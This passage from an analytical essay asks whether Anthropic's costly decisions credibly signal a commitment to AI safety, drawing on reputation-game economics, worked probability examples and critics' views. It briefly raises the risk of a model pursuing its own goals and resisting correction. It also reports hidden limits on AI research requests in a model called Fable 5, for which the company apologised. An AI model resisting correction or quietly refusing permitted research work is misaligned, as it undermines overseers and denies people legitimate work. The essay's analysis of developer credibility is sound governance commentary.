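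Still, a brand strategy explains some acts better than others. It would lead a company to make sacrifices that appeal to the people it wants to impress. A company that sells mainly to businesses would not choose to alarm its customers' lawyers by fighting the Pentagon, or to annoy drug companies by blocking their questions. The more an act offends the people the brand is meant to attract, the more it adds to the evidence from the other acts.

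### Preventing misuse and keeping control

Most of Anthropic's costliest decisions limit what people can do with its models. They do not show how the company would behave if it feared that a model might pursue its own goals and resist correction. A developer could care a great deal about the harm people might do with its models and much less about losing control of them.

It could also have better commercial reasons to address misuse than loss of control, such as the fear of lawsuits. Precautions against loss of control mostly apply inside the company and slow down research. They would interfere directly with the activities in Calvin's third and fourth items, which Anthropic has told investors its business depends on.

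Suppose 60% of developers committed to preventing misuse are also committed to preventing loss of control, compared with 30% of other developers. If an observer's confidence that a developer is committed to preventing misuse rises from 50% to 78%, their confidence that it is committed to preventing loss of control should rise only from 45% to 53%.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that some of its decisions do concern control. It postponed training partly to improve alignment, moved staff to that work, and let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. These cases are among the weaker ones in the table, but they are direct evidence. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, criticises the company at length but accepts that its models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. But customers also want models that behave well, so an opportunist would have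 worked on this too.

### A sincere developer can still be wrong

A developer can be committed to safety without being good at it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that people may be unable to rely on an actor because of its incentives or because of its incompetence. Costly signals can help only with the problem of incentives.

Sincerity may make some mistakes more likely. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals may see any gain over them as a gain for safety, and so find it hard to recognise when it should stop.

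Some of Anthropic's harshest critics make this kind of argument, which does not require accusing the company of pretending. So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the company's conduct makes little sense even on its leaders' own view of the danger. If they build superintelligence only because others would do it less safely, he says, they have a greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The company replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre of its work.

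Outsiders can assess a developer's judgement from its record, separately from its motives. In June, Anthropic apologised for the hidden limits on AI research requests in Fable 5, which Willison (2026) described as tucked away in the model's system card. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends such errors by saying that the right number of mistakes is not zero. That defence is reasonable for a filter that the company can correct within days, but not for an irreversible mistake.

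Suppose an observer is 78% confident that Anthropic would act on a serious danger if it recognised one, and thinks the company has a 70% chance of recognising it in time. The chance that it acts is then about 55%. Increasing the chance of recognition to 90% would raise this to about 70%, as would becoming completely certain of the company's motives. Embedded evaluators could help the company recognise danger, because they can tell a well-meaning developer that it has misread its own tests.

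### When the next promise costs more

A developer that keeps a promise at one cost may break a promise that costs more. In the model's first example, full trust is worth $1,000m to an opportunist and keeping a promise brings it a side benefit of $200m, so it would pay up to $1,200m to keep one. The same opportunist therefore keeps a promise that costs $700m and breaks one that costs $5,000m.

When observers see a developer keep the $700m promise, they can rule out only opportunists who value full trust at less than $500m, because full trust plus the side benefit would not cover the cost for them. Not every committed developer would keep the larger promise either. With the same reward and side benefit, a developer would have to value the safety result at $3,800m or more, and observers could not learn from the earlier promise whether it does.

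A long record does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose an opportunist keeps ten promises that cost $100m each, and its record persuades regulators to leave it alone. If it then saves $5,000m by breaking an eleventh, it comes out $4,000m ahead. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) describes the same logic in a firm that copies an honourable one for a limited number of rounds. If the firm is patient enough, what it gives up in those rounds is negligible compared with what it can earn later.

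Economists disagree about how to model the honest party in such cases. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, assume an honest type that picks its promises strategically but always keeps its word. If such developers exist, a record of kept promises can be evidence about whether a developer will keep larger ones. But a developer of this type would withdraw a promise it no longer meant to keep, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, so its honesty would not guarantee caution. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) instead assumes that every type is tempted to cheat, and examines when each type builds a reputation and when it uses that reputation up by cheating. This assumption seems closer to the position of a company with investors to satisfy.

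Anthropic could soon have far more at stake than in any case in its record. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 also expects that lead to be less than a month, so a longer pause would let a rival overtake Anthropic. Nolan reported that the company's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November. If being overtaken cost it a tenth of that, the loss would be about $100bn, roughly 67 times the highest estimate for the Mythos delay.

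Amodei has made an even larger promise. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Keeping that promise could cost Anthropic most of its value, and the company would decide whether its own belief had changed. Its only past decision involving money on a similar scale is the Public Benefit Fund, whose shares Anthropic still controls.
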